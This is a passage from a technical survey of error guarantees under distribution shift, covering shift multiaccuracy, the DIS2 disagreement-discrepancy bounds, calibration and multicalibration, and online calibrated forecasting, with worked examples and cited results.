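The learner could have worked out the 10% without any test labels, because disc depends only on the inputs and the functions in H, not on the target. For threshold rules, the learner can estimate disc by drawing unlabelled inputs from P and Q and comparing the shares that fall in each interval. The number of inputs needed grows with the VC dimension of H, and for some classes finding the largest difference takes an impractical amount of computation.

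The 4% is different, because err_Q(g) compares g with the target on test inputs. It comes entirely from the labels between 100 and 104, where there are no training inputs. If those labels were 0, λ would be zero, and if all labels from 100 to 110 were 1, λ would be 10%. The training data would be the same in all three cases. Since λ is at least the training error of the best function in H, training data can show that λ is large, but not that it is small.

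Reweighting the training examples to resemble the test inputs can reduce the discrepancy. But Stavropoulos (2026) points out in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that it may also increase λ by an arbitrary amount, and the learner would not detect the increase.

### Shift multiaccuracy

If a learner finds a function whose training error is close to opt, the lowest training error in H, the domain-adaptation bound on its test error is about opt + λ + disc. The first term looks redundant, because λ already includes the training error of g*, which is at least opt. When P and Q are identical and so are the labels, disc = 0 and λ = 2·opt, so the bound is 3·opt, although ordinary learning achieves about opt. Stavropoulos found a different training goal that removes the extra opt.

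It builds on multiaccuracy, an idea from research on algorithmic fairness. Roughly, a predictor is multiaccurate if no function in H can tell its answers from the true labels, in the sense that the answers correlate with each function to the same degree as the labels do. In the one-sided form that Stavropoulos uses, h disagrees with each function g in H on training inputs at most about as often as g is wrong on them. The shift version replaces the training inputs on one side of this comparison with test inputs. The shift multiaccuracy error of h is

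SMAE(h) = the largest value of dis_Q(h, g) − err_P(g) over all g in H.

Computing it takes labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, but no test labels. The test error is at most dis_Q(h, g*) + err_Q(g*), as before, and by definition dis_Q(h, g*) is at most err_P(g*) + SMAE(h). Adding the two errors of g* gives

err_Q(h) ≤ λ + SMAE(h).

Stavropoulos also shows that SMAE(h) is at most the multiaccuracy error on the training distribution plus a discrepancy with one of its two functions fixed as h. Existing algorithms can make the multiaccuracy error as small as desired if ordinary learning is feasible for H, though they may have to return a randomised predictor. The test error is then at most λ plus the discrepancy plus a small ε, with no opt term.

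Suppose, for example, that a class contains only two rules, "always 0" and "always 1", and that 30% of training labels are 1. A conventional learner picks "always 0", with opt = 30%. A multiaccurate learner answers 1 with probability 0.3 on every input. It disagrees with "always 0" on 30% of test inputs, the same rate at which "always 0" is wrong on training inputs. For "always 1", both rates are 70%. The shift multiaccuracy error is therefore zero, and λ alone bounds the test error.

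If every label in use is 1, λ is 70%, the sum of the errors of "always 1" on the two distributions. The conventional predictor is wrong every time and the randomised one 70% of the time. If every label in use is 0, λ is 30%. The conventional predictor is then always right, and the randomised one is wrong 30% of the time. So the new method has the better guarantee but not always the lower error. The randomised predictor's error equals λ in both cases, but nothing in the data indicates whether λ is 30% or 70%.

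Stavropoulos proves that SMAE(h) is exactly the largest amount by which the test error can exceed λ, over all possible labellings of the test inputs. No smaller quantity computed without test labels can bound this excess for every labelling. Joint error stays in the bound because, as Ben-David and colleagues explained in their impossibility theorems, test labels may be unrelated to anything the learner has seen unless joint error is limited. Stavropoulos also applies the benchmark to learners that may reject a whole test set, and judges them only on how far their error exceeds λ.

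### Searching for a rival classifier

For neural networks, the domain-adaptation bound is usually too loose to be useful. The discrepancy takes the worst pair of functions in the class, and a flexible class nearly always contains two that agree on the training inputs and disagree on the test inputs. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, proposed a method called DIS2 that bounds the error of one trained network h instead of the whole class. It starts from the identity

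err_Q(h) = err_P(h) + [dis_Q(h, f) − dis_P(h, f)],

which holds because an error is a disagreement with the target f. The bracket is unknown, so DIS2 searches for a rival classifier g that makes dis_Q(h, g) − dis_P(h, g) as large as possible, and uses this value in its place.

The search keeps the trained network's internal features, or only its final scores for each class, and trains a rival linear classifier on top of them. The training loss is lower when the rival agrees with h on training inputs and disagrees with h on test inputs. Rosenfeld and Garg repeat the search from several starting points and keep the rival with the largest difference on inputs held back from the search. If h has a training-distribution error of 5%, and the best rival disagrees with it on 2% of training inputs and 40% of test inputs, the bound is 5% + 38% = 43%, plus an allowance for sampling error. This allowance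 is about 3.4 percentage points for 10,000 inputs from each distribution and a permitted failure probability of 1%.

The bound assumes that the true target would not produce a larger difference than the rival. Rosenfeld and Garg do not prove this assumption, which is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. They defend it by noting that nobody chooses the true labels to make h fail. If the labels were the worst possible, test accuracy would be 0%, which does not happen in practice. They also checked the assumption afterwards using test labels. They could establish with high probability that it held on more than half of their datasets, and they never found significant evidence against it.

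However, the assumption can fail. Suppose the training numbers are odd and the test numbers are even. Any threshold rule that agrees with "always 0" on the odd numbers disagrees with it on at most 0.1% of the even ones. DIS2 with threshold rules as rivals would therefore give an error bound of about 0.1%, but if the target alternates, with 0 for odd numbers and 1 for even ones, the actual test error of "always 0" is 100%.

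Rosenfeld and Garg tested DIS2 on 11 image collections with many kinds of shift and compared it with four earlier methods that estimate accuracy from the network's confidence on unlabelled test inputs. The table shows how often the true error was no larger than the predicted error and how far, on average, the predicted accuracy was from the true accuracy. Domain-adversarial networks, in the last column, are trained to make their features look the same for P and Q.

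| Method | Prediction held, other networks | Average gap, other networks | Prediction held, domain-adversarial networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10% | 10.9 points | 3% |
| Difference of confidences | 17% | 10.6 points | 2% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 29% | 6.7 points | 13% |
| Confidence optimal transport | 26% | 7.0 points | 17% |
| DIS2, final scores | 99% | 14.9 points | 75% |
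| DIS2, all features | 100% | 28.1 points | 100% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier methods, which aim for a good estimate and not an upper bound. But an estimate that erred equally often in both directions would hold as a bound about half the time, and these methods held only 10% to 29% of the time, so they were systematically too optimistic. Their overestimates also grew as the true accuracy fell. DIS2 was safer because it was more pessimistic. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted DIS2's weaker result on domain-adversarial networks, since features that look the same for P and Q make it hard for any rival classifier to agree on P and disagree on Q.

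Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, repeated the test on most of the same collections and added one of online comments. DIS2 with final scores again held in 99% and 75% of cases. They noticed that where training and test inputs overlap, the search rewards the rival both for agreeing and for disagreeing with h, which makes the bound more pessimistic than necessary. Their version reduces the reward for disagreement on test inputs that resemble training inputs. On networks without domain-adversarial training, this cut the average gap from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the bound then held in only 93% of cases. DIS2 avoids the λ term only by assuming covariate shift, and Mishra and Liu also show that λ returns as an extra term in the bound if the labelling rule can differ between training and use.

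The search for a rival is another weakness. Training by small adjustments cannot directly maximise a count of disagreements, so DIS2 uses a smooth substitute. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with more than two classes, a rival that is optimal for the substitute may fall short of the largest possible difference, even with unlimited data. When it does, the bound is too low. The paper also introduces a substitute without this flaw, which found the largest difference in almost 80% of 130 cases.

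In the same replication, the bounds from both substitutes failed more often than allowed when the permitted failure probability was small. Rosenfeld and Garg had reported failure rates within the limit, but only for networks without domain-adversarial training. Marchant and colleagues included domain-adversarial networks, which may explain part of the difference.

Marchant and colleagues also altered up to half of the test images, changing each pixel by at most a small amount, to widen the gap between the bound and the true error. They concluded that the assumptions behind such bounds may not always hold in practice. An attacker who chooses the inputs can achieve much the same effect as one who chooses the true labels to make h fail, so arguing that nobody chooses the labels this way does not defend the bound here.

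## Calibration: a guarantee about averages

The bounds in the last section limit a predictor's overall error rate without showing which of its answers are wrong. Confidence looks more useful, because the predictor attaches it to each answer, and a developer can check it against test data without assuming anything about the target. Calibration is the usual check. Let conf(X) be the confidence that a predictor gives its answer on input X, and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The predictor is calibrated on P if

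Pr[Y = 1 | conf(X) = v] = v

for every value v that it uses, with X drawn from P. The same definition fits forecasts of an event, with Y = 1 if the event happens. Meteorologists studied it first, to judge forecasts of rain. The 1,000 forecasts in this table are perfectly calibrated.

| Forecast chance of rain | Days with this forecast | Days on which it rained |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 50 |
| 40% | 300 | 120 |
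| 80% | 200 | 160 |

It rained on 330 of the 1,000 days. A forecaster who announced 33% every morning would also be perfectly calibrated, but would not distinguish one day from another. A forecaster who announced 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry day would be perfectly calibrated too. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, prove that every calibrated predictor divides the inputs into groups and predicts the average outcome of the group for each input in it. The groups can range in size from all the days together to single days.

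Such averages are enough for some decisions. Suppose a missed illness is nine times as harmful as a false alarm. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (Gao, Parameswaran and Peng, 2017) shows that a doctor who knows only a calibrated forecast minimizes average harm by acting whenever the forecast is at least 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. This holds for patients drawn from P, but it may fail if the doctor also knows which group a patient belongs to, or if most of the doctor's patients come from one group.

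### Measuring calibration

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a predictor's confidence and how often it is right at that confidence:

ECE = E | Pr[Y = 1 | conf(X)] − conf(X) |.

If the forecaster in the table had announced 90% instead of 80% on the 200 days in the last row, the gap would be 10 percentage points on a fifth of the days, so the ECE would be 2%. Many predictors rarely give the same confidence twice, so developers sort the predictions into bins, such as 80% to 90%, and compare averages within each bin. Binning underestimates the ECE of such predictors because overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin cancel out.

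ECE is also very sensitive to small changes in the forecasts. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, adapted here to rain. If it rains on 75% of days and the forecast is always 75%, the ECE is zero. Suppose the forecast is lowered to 74.9% on the days when it will rain and raised to 75.1% on the others. It then always rains after a forecast of 74.9% and never after 75.1%, so the ECE jumps to about 37.5%. Someone who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is at least 75% will now be wrong every day.

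Rossellini and colleagues propose the cutoff calibration error instead. For each interval of confidence, it multiplies the share of predictions in the interval by their average gap, and it reports the largest result. Gao and colleagues had used almost the same measure. For any fixed predictor, one can estimate the cutoff calibration error from a sample. With a million examples, the estimate is proven to be within about 2.2 percentage points of the true value with 95% probability.

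### A subgroup on which every answer is wrong

Suppose a predictor reads a million lung scans from P and gives each answer 99% confidence. It is wrong on all 10,000 scans that came from portable machines and right on the other 990,000. It is therefore right 99% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated.

A clinic with only portable machines will get a wrong answer every time, always with 99% confidence. If half the scans in another clinic come from portable machines, half its answers will be wrong. The predictor is still perfectly calibrated on P, so further calibration tests on P would not detect a problem.

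Calibration means that a fraction 1 − v of predictions with confidence v are wrong, but it does not restrict where these errors fall. If a subgroup makes up a share g of the predictions, its error rate can be as high as (1 − v)/g, or 100% if g is no larger than 1 − v. At 99% confidence, a subgroup with a 10% share can have an error rate of 10%, and one with a 1% share can have an error rate of 100%. At 99.99% confidence, a subgroup can still be entirely wrong if it makes up no more than one prediction in 10,000. The bounded density ratio also gives 100% for the first clinic, since portable scans are 100 times more likely there than under P, and 100 × 1% = 100%.

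Calibration on P also places no limit on confident errors outside its support, such as those on the COVID scans.

### Why samples cannot certify individual probabilities

A stricter standard would require the confidence to be close to the true probability for each input, not only on average over a group. Gao and colleagues prove that no test on samples can certify this if inputs almost never repeat.

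Suppose a forecast gives every person a 70% chance of falling ill. In one world, each person really does have a 70% chance, so the forecast is exactly right for everyone. In another world, each person's outcome is already fixed, and a random 70% of people are certain to fall ill. The forecast is then off by 30 points for those people and 70 points for the rest, or 42 points on average. The forecast is calibrated in both worlds, and a sample in which nobody appears twice looks the same in both.

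The theorem covers every test that uses n labelled examples, if each input has a probability below 1/(10n²). For 10,000 examples, this means a probability below one in a billion, which is realistic for photographs or documents. The chance that any input repeats in the sample is then under 5%. No such test can both accept with probability above 2/3 whenever the forecasts match the true probabilities exactly and accept with probability below 1/3 whenever they are far off on average, which in the example means off by more than 15 points. Where a target function fixes the correct answer to every input, as with the lung scans, the true probabilities are all 0 or 1, as in the second world.

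Gao and colleagues also ran a simulation with computer-generated documents, for which they could calculate the true probability of each topic. The estimates from logistic regression, a standard classifier, were on average far from these probabilities, yet they were almost perfectly calibrated.

Calibration becomes impossible to guarantee if the groups are too fine. Two popular ways to recalibrate a predictor are Platt scaling, which passes its scores through a fitted S-shaped curve, and temperature scaling, which divides a network's scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Both give different outputs for different scores. If scores never repeat, each group contains at most one example, so its true average is as hard to find as the probability of a single input. Gupta and colleagues prove that no method of this type can guarantee, for every distribution and every original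 predictor, that the calibration error shrinks to zero as the data grow. Such a guarantee requires a predictor whose possible outputs are countable, meaning they could be written as a list. Rossellini and colleagues show that if a method guarantees a low ECE for every distribution from n examples, its forecasts will usually take at most about n² values wherever outcomes are noisy.

It is enough to sort the scores into a finite number of bins and replace each score with the observed frequency in its bin. With ten bins of 10,000 examples each, the bound of Gupta and colleagues puts every bin's observed frequency within 2 percentage points of its true value, with 95% probability. The true value is the bin's average under P, so one of the bins could still hold the portable scans.

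### Multicalibration

*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024) cites a 2019 finding by Obermeyer and colleagues that calibration error differed by race in systems for managing the care of high-risk patients. If a hospital offers extra care to patients above a fixed risk score, such differences can give some groups less access to that care.

Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Multicalibration*, proposed a stronger requirement. The developer specifies a class of groups, which may overlap, and the predictor must be calibrated within every one:

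Pr[Y = 1 | conf(X) = v and X is in group G] = v, for every v and every G in the class.

Repeated correction can achieve this. Suppose a forecast gives everyone a 60% risk of a disease, and the true rates in four equal-sized sets of patients are as follows.

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 60 | 90% | 70% |
| 60 or under | 50% | 30% |

The overall rate is 60%, so the forecast is calibrated. The groups to check are everyone, people over 60, and smokers.

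1. The rate among people over 60 is 80%, so their forecast rises to 80%.
2. Everyone who still has a forecast of 60% is now 60 or under. Their rate is 40%, so their forecast falls to 40%.
3. Among smokers with a forecast of 80%, the rate is 90%, so their forecast rises to 90%. This leaves only non-smokers at 80%, and their forecast falls to 70%.
4. The same check on the younger patients replaces 40% with 50% for smokers and 30% for non-smokers.

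The forecast now matches all four rates. The process has to recheck groups, because correcting the forecast for one group can make it wrong for another. It still ends, because every correction reduces the mean squared error. If a correction applies to a share p of the inputs and moves their forecast by γ to the observed rate, the error falls by pγ². The error starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below 0, so there are at most 1/(pγ²) corrections at least this large. If each one affects at least 1% of inputs and moves the forecast by at least 10 percentage points, there are at most 10,000.

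The result depends on which groups the developer checks. If a rare gene makes illness certain for a few of the younger non-smokers, their forecast stays at 30% unless the developer checks carriers of the gene as a group and has data on enough of them to measure their rate of illness. In the lung-scan example, checking scans from the portable machines as a group would lower the confidence on those scans from 99% to 0%.

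### Which shifts multicalibration covers

A shift from P to Q changes how much weight each input receives, so a class of groups can also represent a class of shifts. Replace membership of a group, which is 0 or 1, with a weight w(x), and require

E_P[w(X)(Y − conf(X)) | conf(X) = v] = 0

for every w in the class and every v. Under covariate shift, if w is the density ratio q(x)/p(x), weighting the training inputs by w gives exactly the average over Q. The predictor is therefore calibrated on Q too. For the clinic with only portable machines, w is 100 for portable scans and 0 for all others, so checking that one group is enough. The condition also carries over to sums, so a class that contains "portable" and "everyone" covers any clinic that differs from P only in its share of portable scans. It need not cover a clinic that uses portable machines only on children, unless the class includes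 that combination.

No class of groups covers a shift to inputs outside the support of P.

Someone who knows the density ratio can use it to reweight the calibration data for a particular Q. Gupta and colleagues prove a guarantee for this method, but their bound on the error grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest weights. For the clinic where half the scans come from portable machines, the weights are 50 and about 0.5, so the bound is nearly 10,000 times larger than it would be with equal weights.

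Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, use multicalibration to avoid reweighting for each new population. They consider using a study of one population to estimate average outcomes in many others. To make an estimate, a user averages the predictor's forecasts over unlabelled people from the new population. According to the summary in *HappyMap* (2023), this estimate is competitive with the best one in the class of reweightings considered, even though the developer never saw the new population. If the true density ratio is in that class, the estimate is guaranteed to be good.

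If the ratio w is not in the class but some h in the class is close to it, the average forecast on Q is wrong by at most the average of |w − h| under P, since Y and the forecast differ by at most 1. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) likewise measures how far the true ratio is from the nearest reweighting in the class. This distance depends on Q, so it cannot be determined from labelled training data. Unlabelled inputs from Q can help estimate it, within the limits of density ratio estimation.

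Multicalibration can, in theory, also limit prediction error. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, prove that under every covered shift, a multicalibrated predictor has a mean squared error within 3γ of the best possible. This requires very precise calibration and a class rich enough to improve on a constant forecast wherever a substantial improvement exists. For a predictor with ten output values and γ = 0.01, which allows an excess error of 0.03, the mean squared calibration gap must be below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, too small for any realistic sample to confirm.

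### Calibration across several training domains

Developers often cannot name the relevant groups but have data from several domains, such as hospitals or regions. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) proposed checking calibration in each domain separately. For example, a predictor might give some patients at two hospitals a 90% chance of illness. If 85% of those patients are ill at one hospital and 95% at the other, the predictor may rely on something that varies between hospitals, such as the marks technicians put on X-rays.

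Suppose a predictor must classify pictures of coloured digits as low or high. The digit's shape indicates the right answer 75% of the time in every domain. Its colour does so 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in another of the same size, but only 10% of the time in use. A predictor that relies on colour with 85% confidence is calibrated on the combined training data but off by 5 points in each domain. One that relies on shape with 75% confidence is calibrated in both. Choosing by calibration in each domain would therefore favour shape, which is far better in use, even though colour is more accurate on the training data.

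But if colour had predicted the label correctly 85% of the time in both training domains, the colour-based predictor would also have passed this check. The domains would then contain no evidence that colour is unreliable, just as the training inputs up to 1 contained no evidence about the label at 1.5.

Wald and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a predictor calibrated in every training domain must give no weight to unstable features, and so stays calibrated in new domains. The predictor must be linear, and the features must be normally distributed given the label. The stable features must have the same relationship to the label in every domain. There must be more than twice as many training domains as unstable features, so if each domain were a hospital, 500 unstable features would require more than 1,000 hospitals. The domains must also differ from one another in a general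 way that rules out only exceptional coincidences. The theorem assumes that each domain's distribution is known exactly, not estimated from a finite sample. They regard the theorem as motivation for their method, not as a full justification.

They tested the idea on neural networks, using datasets from WILDS, a collection of real-world distribution shifts. One method, robust calibration, adjusts a trained network's outputs to reduce the largest squared error in any training domain. Another, CLOvE, retrains the network's top layers with a penalty for miscalibration in each domain. The table gives the average accuracy over four runs for networks first trained in the ordinary way.

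| Task and test data | Ordinary training | Robust calibration | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land use in satellite images, worst new region | 32.6% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| Tumours in tissue images, new hospital | 66.7% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| Toxic online comments, average over groups | 63.7% | 79.0% | 80.4% |

On tissue images, the standard deviation between runs also fell from 14.4 points to 4.9 with CLOvE. The benefit was much smaller in a test of estimating wealth from satellite images of new countries, where robust calibration raised the correlation with measured wealth from 0.832 to 0.834. These are good results for a simple method, but they do not bound the worst-case error. The best network in the table's first row was still wrong on more than half the images from the worst region, and Wald and colleagues expect the method to fail in some cases.

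Wu and colleagues later connected this approach to multicalibration. They let the weights depend on the outcome as well as the input, which allows for shifts that change the relation between the two. Calibration in every domain is then a form of multicalibration on the combined data, with one density ratio per domain. If the mean squared calibration gap is at most α for each ratio, no adjustment of the predictor's outputs can reduce its mean squared error in any domain by more than 2√α. The error can still be large, because a predictor that always forecasts the average outcome meets the condition if that average is the same in every domain.

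Stability can also reduce accuracy. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the outcome is a cause x₁ plus random noise, and a second feature x₂ is the outcome plus more noise. If both noises have variance 1, the best predictor in training averages x₁ and x₂ and has a mean squared error of 0.5. It fails the extended calibration condition for a weight that depends on the gap between the outcome and x₂. Predicting from x₁ alone satisfies the condition, but the error doubles to 1. If the class of weights is too rich, no predictor can satisfy the condition for all of them. Wu and colleagues report that their algorithm did better than existing methods on poverty, income and power-consumption data.

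Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning*, show that training a single predictor to keep its loss low on the worst of several distributions can leave its calibration uneven across them. Under standard conditions, the optimal predictor is the one that would be best for the distribution whose outcomes are hardest to predict. It is calibrated on that distribution, but not necessarily on the others.

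Suppose half the people in one population and a tenth in another have a disease, and the inputs don't show which population a person belongs to. Forecasting 50% for everyone gives a mean squared error of 0.25 in both populations. Any other forecast does worse in the first population, so 50% minimises the worst-case loss. It is perfectly calibrated in the first population but 40 points too high in the second. Verma and colleagues give only an upper limit on the square of such a gap, equal to the difference between the lowest achievable losses on the two distributions. Here the limit is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, which is 40% squared, so the gap is as large as the limit allows. Lowering the forecast to 10% would move the 40-point gap to the first population.

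## Randomised forecasting: calibration on any sequence

The guarantees in the last section all hold for a distribution P and can fail after a shift to Q. A forecaster who learns the outcome after every forecast doesn't need to rely on P. By choosing forecasts partly at random, the forecaster can stay calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an opponent.

### The forecasting game

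The game lasts T rounds. In each round, the forecaster states a probability that the outcome will be 1 (rain, for example), and nature chooses the outcome, 0 or 1. They choose simultaneously, and both choices then become public. "Nature" stands for whatever produces the outcomes. The forecaster assumes nothing about it, so it may follow a fixed sequence, flip coins or react to past forecasts.

If the forecaster announced p on n(p) days, and it rained on m(p) of them, the total calibration error is

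error = sum of |m(p) − p · n(p)| over all forecasts p.

For example, if the forecast was 70% on 100 days and it rained on 60 of them, those days add 10 to the total. Dividing the total by T gives the expected calibration error, computed over the T rounds instead of P. The forecaster succeeds if this error shrinks to zero as T grows.

### Why a fixed rule can fail

If a forecaster follows a fixed rule without random choices, anyone who knows the rule can work out each forecast in advance from the past rounds. It is therefore possible to construct a sequence in which it rains whenever the forecast is below 1/2 and stays dry otherwise. Forecasts below 1/2 are then too low by more than 1/2, and all other forecasts are too high by at least 1/2, so the average error is at least 1/2 however long the sequence is. Oakes and Dawid gave different proofs in 1985 that no such rule is calibrated on every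 sequence, according to *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008).

In 1982, Dawid proved a theorem that seems to conflict with this. A Bayesian forecaster starts with a probability for every possible sequence of weather, and each day announces the probability of rain given the weather so far. Dawid showed that she assigns probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. Under her own probabilities, the expected difference between outcome and forecast is zero every day, whatever happened before, so the differences largely cancel over many days with the same forecast.

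But her forecasts also follow a fixed rule, so there is a sequence on which her average error is at least 1/2. Each outcome in that sequence is one to which she gave a probability of at most 1/2. She therefore gives the first T outcomes together a probability of at most 1/2^T, which for 100 days is less than one in 10³⁰. By Dawid's theorem, she doesn't expect such a sequence, but it can still occur.

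### Randomising between neighbouring forecasts

In 1998, Foster and Vohra published a proof that a forecaster who randomises can keep the expected calibration error small on every sequence. According to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), several journals had rejected the paper on the grounds that the result could not be true, and it came out seven years after its first version.

Randomising helps because the outcome cannot depend on which forecast is drawn. Foster's 1999 procedure randomises only between two very close forecasts, such as 29.99% and 30.01%, but the idea is easier to follow with 30% and 40%. Suppose there have been six more rainy days than expected among the 30% days and three fewer among the 40% days. The forecaster then announces 30% with probability 1/3 and 40% with probability 2/3.

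Rain would increase the error at 30% if the forecaster announced 30%, or reduce the error at 40% if the forecaster announced 40%. A dry day would do the opposite. The forecaster gives the smaller probability to the forecast with the larger error, so the two effects nearly cancel. The expected sum of the squared errors rises by about 0.8 if it rains and 0.5 if it stays dry. If the forecaster had announced 30% without randomising, rain would have raised the sum by 8.9.

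Foster and Hart (2021) call this method forecast hedging in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, and show that the main calibration results all follow from it. They note that "forecasting" is a misnomer and suggest "backcasting", because the method improves the record of past forecasts and makes no actual prediction about tomorrow.

### The minimax proof

Hart found a short proof in 1995 that also shows how many rounds are enough.

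1. Make the game finite by allowing only N evenly spaced forecasts. For N = 10, these are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Every probability is then within 1/(2N) of an allowed forecast.
2. Suppose the forecaster knows nature's strategy, which may itself involve random choices. The forecaster can then calculate the chance of rain each day and announce the nearest allowed forecast. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the average error.
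3. Chance adds the rest. Over n days with the same forecast, the number of rainy days typically differs from its expected value by at most √n/2. If N forecasts share T days, these differences add up to at most √(NT)/2. Divided by T, this is at most 1/(2N) once T is at least N³. The average error is then at most 1/N.
4. Drop the assumption that the forecaster knows nature's strategy. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers games in which each player has finitely many strategies and may choose among them at random. If a player has a reply that achieves some expected result against each strategy of the opponent, including the randomised ones, then the player also has a single randomised strategy that achieves this result against all of them.

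So a single randomised strategy has an expected average error of at most 1/N, however the outcomes are chosen. This bound reaches 10% after 1,000 rounds and 1% after a million.

The fourth step would fail without randomisation, as the game of matching pennies illustrates. One player wins if the two coins show the same side. That player can answer heads with heads and tails with tails, but no single choice wins against both. Hart's proof shows only that a good strategy exists, while Foster's procedure gives one explicitly.

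### How fast the error can shrink

Hart's bound allows a total error of order T^(2/3), and nobody improved this exponent for over two decades. *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) proved that a smaller exponent is possible but did not give its value. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gave the first explicit value, 0.662942288. Ignoring constant factors, this lowers the bound on total error over a million rounds from 10,000 to about 9,500.

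Both proofs turn calibration into a board game played on a row of cells. The first player points to an empty cell. The second player may remove minus signs to the left of that cell and plus signs to its right, and then puts a plus or a minus in the cell. The first player wants many signs left at the end, and the second wants few. Each cell stands for a range of probabilities, and a plus marks a forecast that has been too low so far. If today's chance of rain lies further to the left, the forecaster can cancel the old error by announcing the marked forecast, which is too high for today, so the second player may remove the plus. The fewer signs the second player can leave on the board, the lower the calibration error the forecaster can guarantee.

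These proofs also rely on the minimax theorem and don't provide a practical algorithm. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, gives an algorithm whose computing time grows like T^3.5 times a logarithm. A million rounds would take around 10²² steps, although theorists count this growth rate as efficient.

Fair coin flips alone force a total error of order √T. Qiao and Valiant raised this lower bound to T^0.528 in 2021. Dagan and colleagues then raised it to T^0.54389, which holds even when the outcomes don't depend on the forecasts. Over a million rounds, T^0.54389 is about 1,800, again ignoring constants. The best exponent is between 0.54389 and 0.662942288, but its exact value is unknown.

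People who act on the forecasts may lose less than these totals suggest. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes an algorithm by Hu and Wu for users who take the forecasts at face value. For every decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, these users lose in total at most order √T · log T more than they would with the best fixed rule for turning forecasts into actions.

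### Smooth calibration

Ordinary calibration treats 29.99% and 30.01% as unrelated forecasts. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) gives an example in which it rained on 10 of the 200 days with a forecast of 30.01% and on 80 of the 100 days with a forecast of 29.99%. Each forecast was far off, but overall it rained on 90 of the 300 days, which is exactly 30%.

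Smooth calibration groups nearby forecasts in this way. The smooth calibration error is

the largest value of the sum of f(forecast) × (outcome − forecast) over all rounds,

where f can be any function with values between −1 and 1 that changes by at most 1 per unit. Such a function must give nearly the same weight to 29.99% and 30.01%, so their errors can cancel.

With this measure, the forecaster does not need to randomise. If nature chooses rain exactly when the forecast is below 1/2, the forecaster can alternate between 50.01% and 49.99%. It then rains every other day, and all the forecasts are close to 50%. Foster and Hart proved that a deterministic procedure can guarantee a small smooth calibration error against every strategy, even if nature sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.

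Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) found a very simple procedure in *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T+1 Distance to Calibration*. They measure error by the distance to calibration, the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) proposed this measure in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*. The smooth calibration error is at most twice this distance.

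The allowed forecasts are 0, 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1. The forecaster records the errors of an imaginary colleague who sees each outcome before choosing a forecast. In each round, the forecaster finds two neighbouring values where the colleague's past forecasts of the lower value were not too high overall and those of the upper value were not too low overall. Such a pair always exists, because a forecast of 0 is never too high and a forecast of 1 is never too low.

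The colleague picks the upper value if the outcome is 1 and the lower value if it is 0. Each new error offsets the old ones, so the colleague's accumulated error at each value stays at 1 or less, and the total across all values is at most m + 1. The real forecaster announces either of the two values, so each forecast differs from the colleague's by at most 1/m. Over T rounds, these differences add at most T/m. With m = √T, the distance to calibration is at most 2√T + 1, or about 0.2% per round over a million rounds.

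Ji and Gu (2026) proved in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* that no forecaster can guarantee a smooth calibration error of lower order than √T. The best previous lower bound was T^(1/3). Fair coin flips are not enough to prove the new bound, because Qiao and Zheng (2024) showed in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* that a forecaster can adjust the forecasts slightly to offset past errors. On coin flips, this keeps the error down to a power of log T.

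In Ji and Gu's construction, adjusting forecasts to offset past errors creates new calibration error. If there has been more rain than forecast, nature raises the chance of rain above 1/2. To offset the past error, the forecaster must then forecast above that higher chance, and those forecasts are themselves miscalibrated. If the gap between total rain and total forecasts reaches √T/3, nature repeats the same outcome until the end so that the gap cannot shrink. The expected smooth calibration error is at least 9√T/155, or about 58 over a million rounds.

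*The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) explains that smooth calibration is also less useful for decisions than ordinary calibration. Someone who acts on the forecasts of 50.01% and 49.99% can make the wrong decision about carrying an umbrella every day, as with the forecasts of 74.9% and 75.1% in the last section. The forecaster no longer has to randomise, but to avoid this problem the user has to add a small random number to each forecast before acting on it. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the loss is then close to that of comparable forecasts with the same kind of noise, even if those are reinterpreted in the best possible way. For an average smooth calibration error of 0.01, the noise would be about ±0.1, and the extra loss would be of the same order.

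### Three conditions

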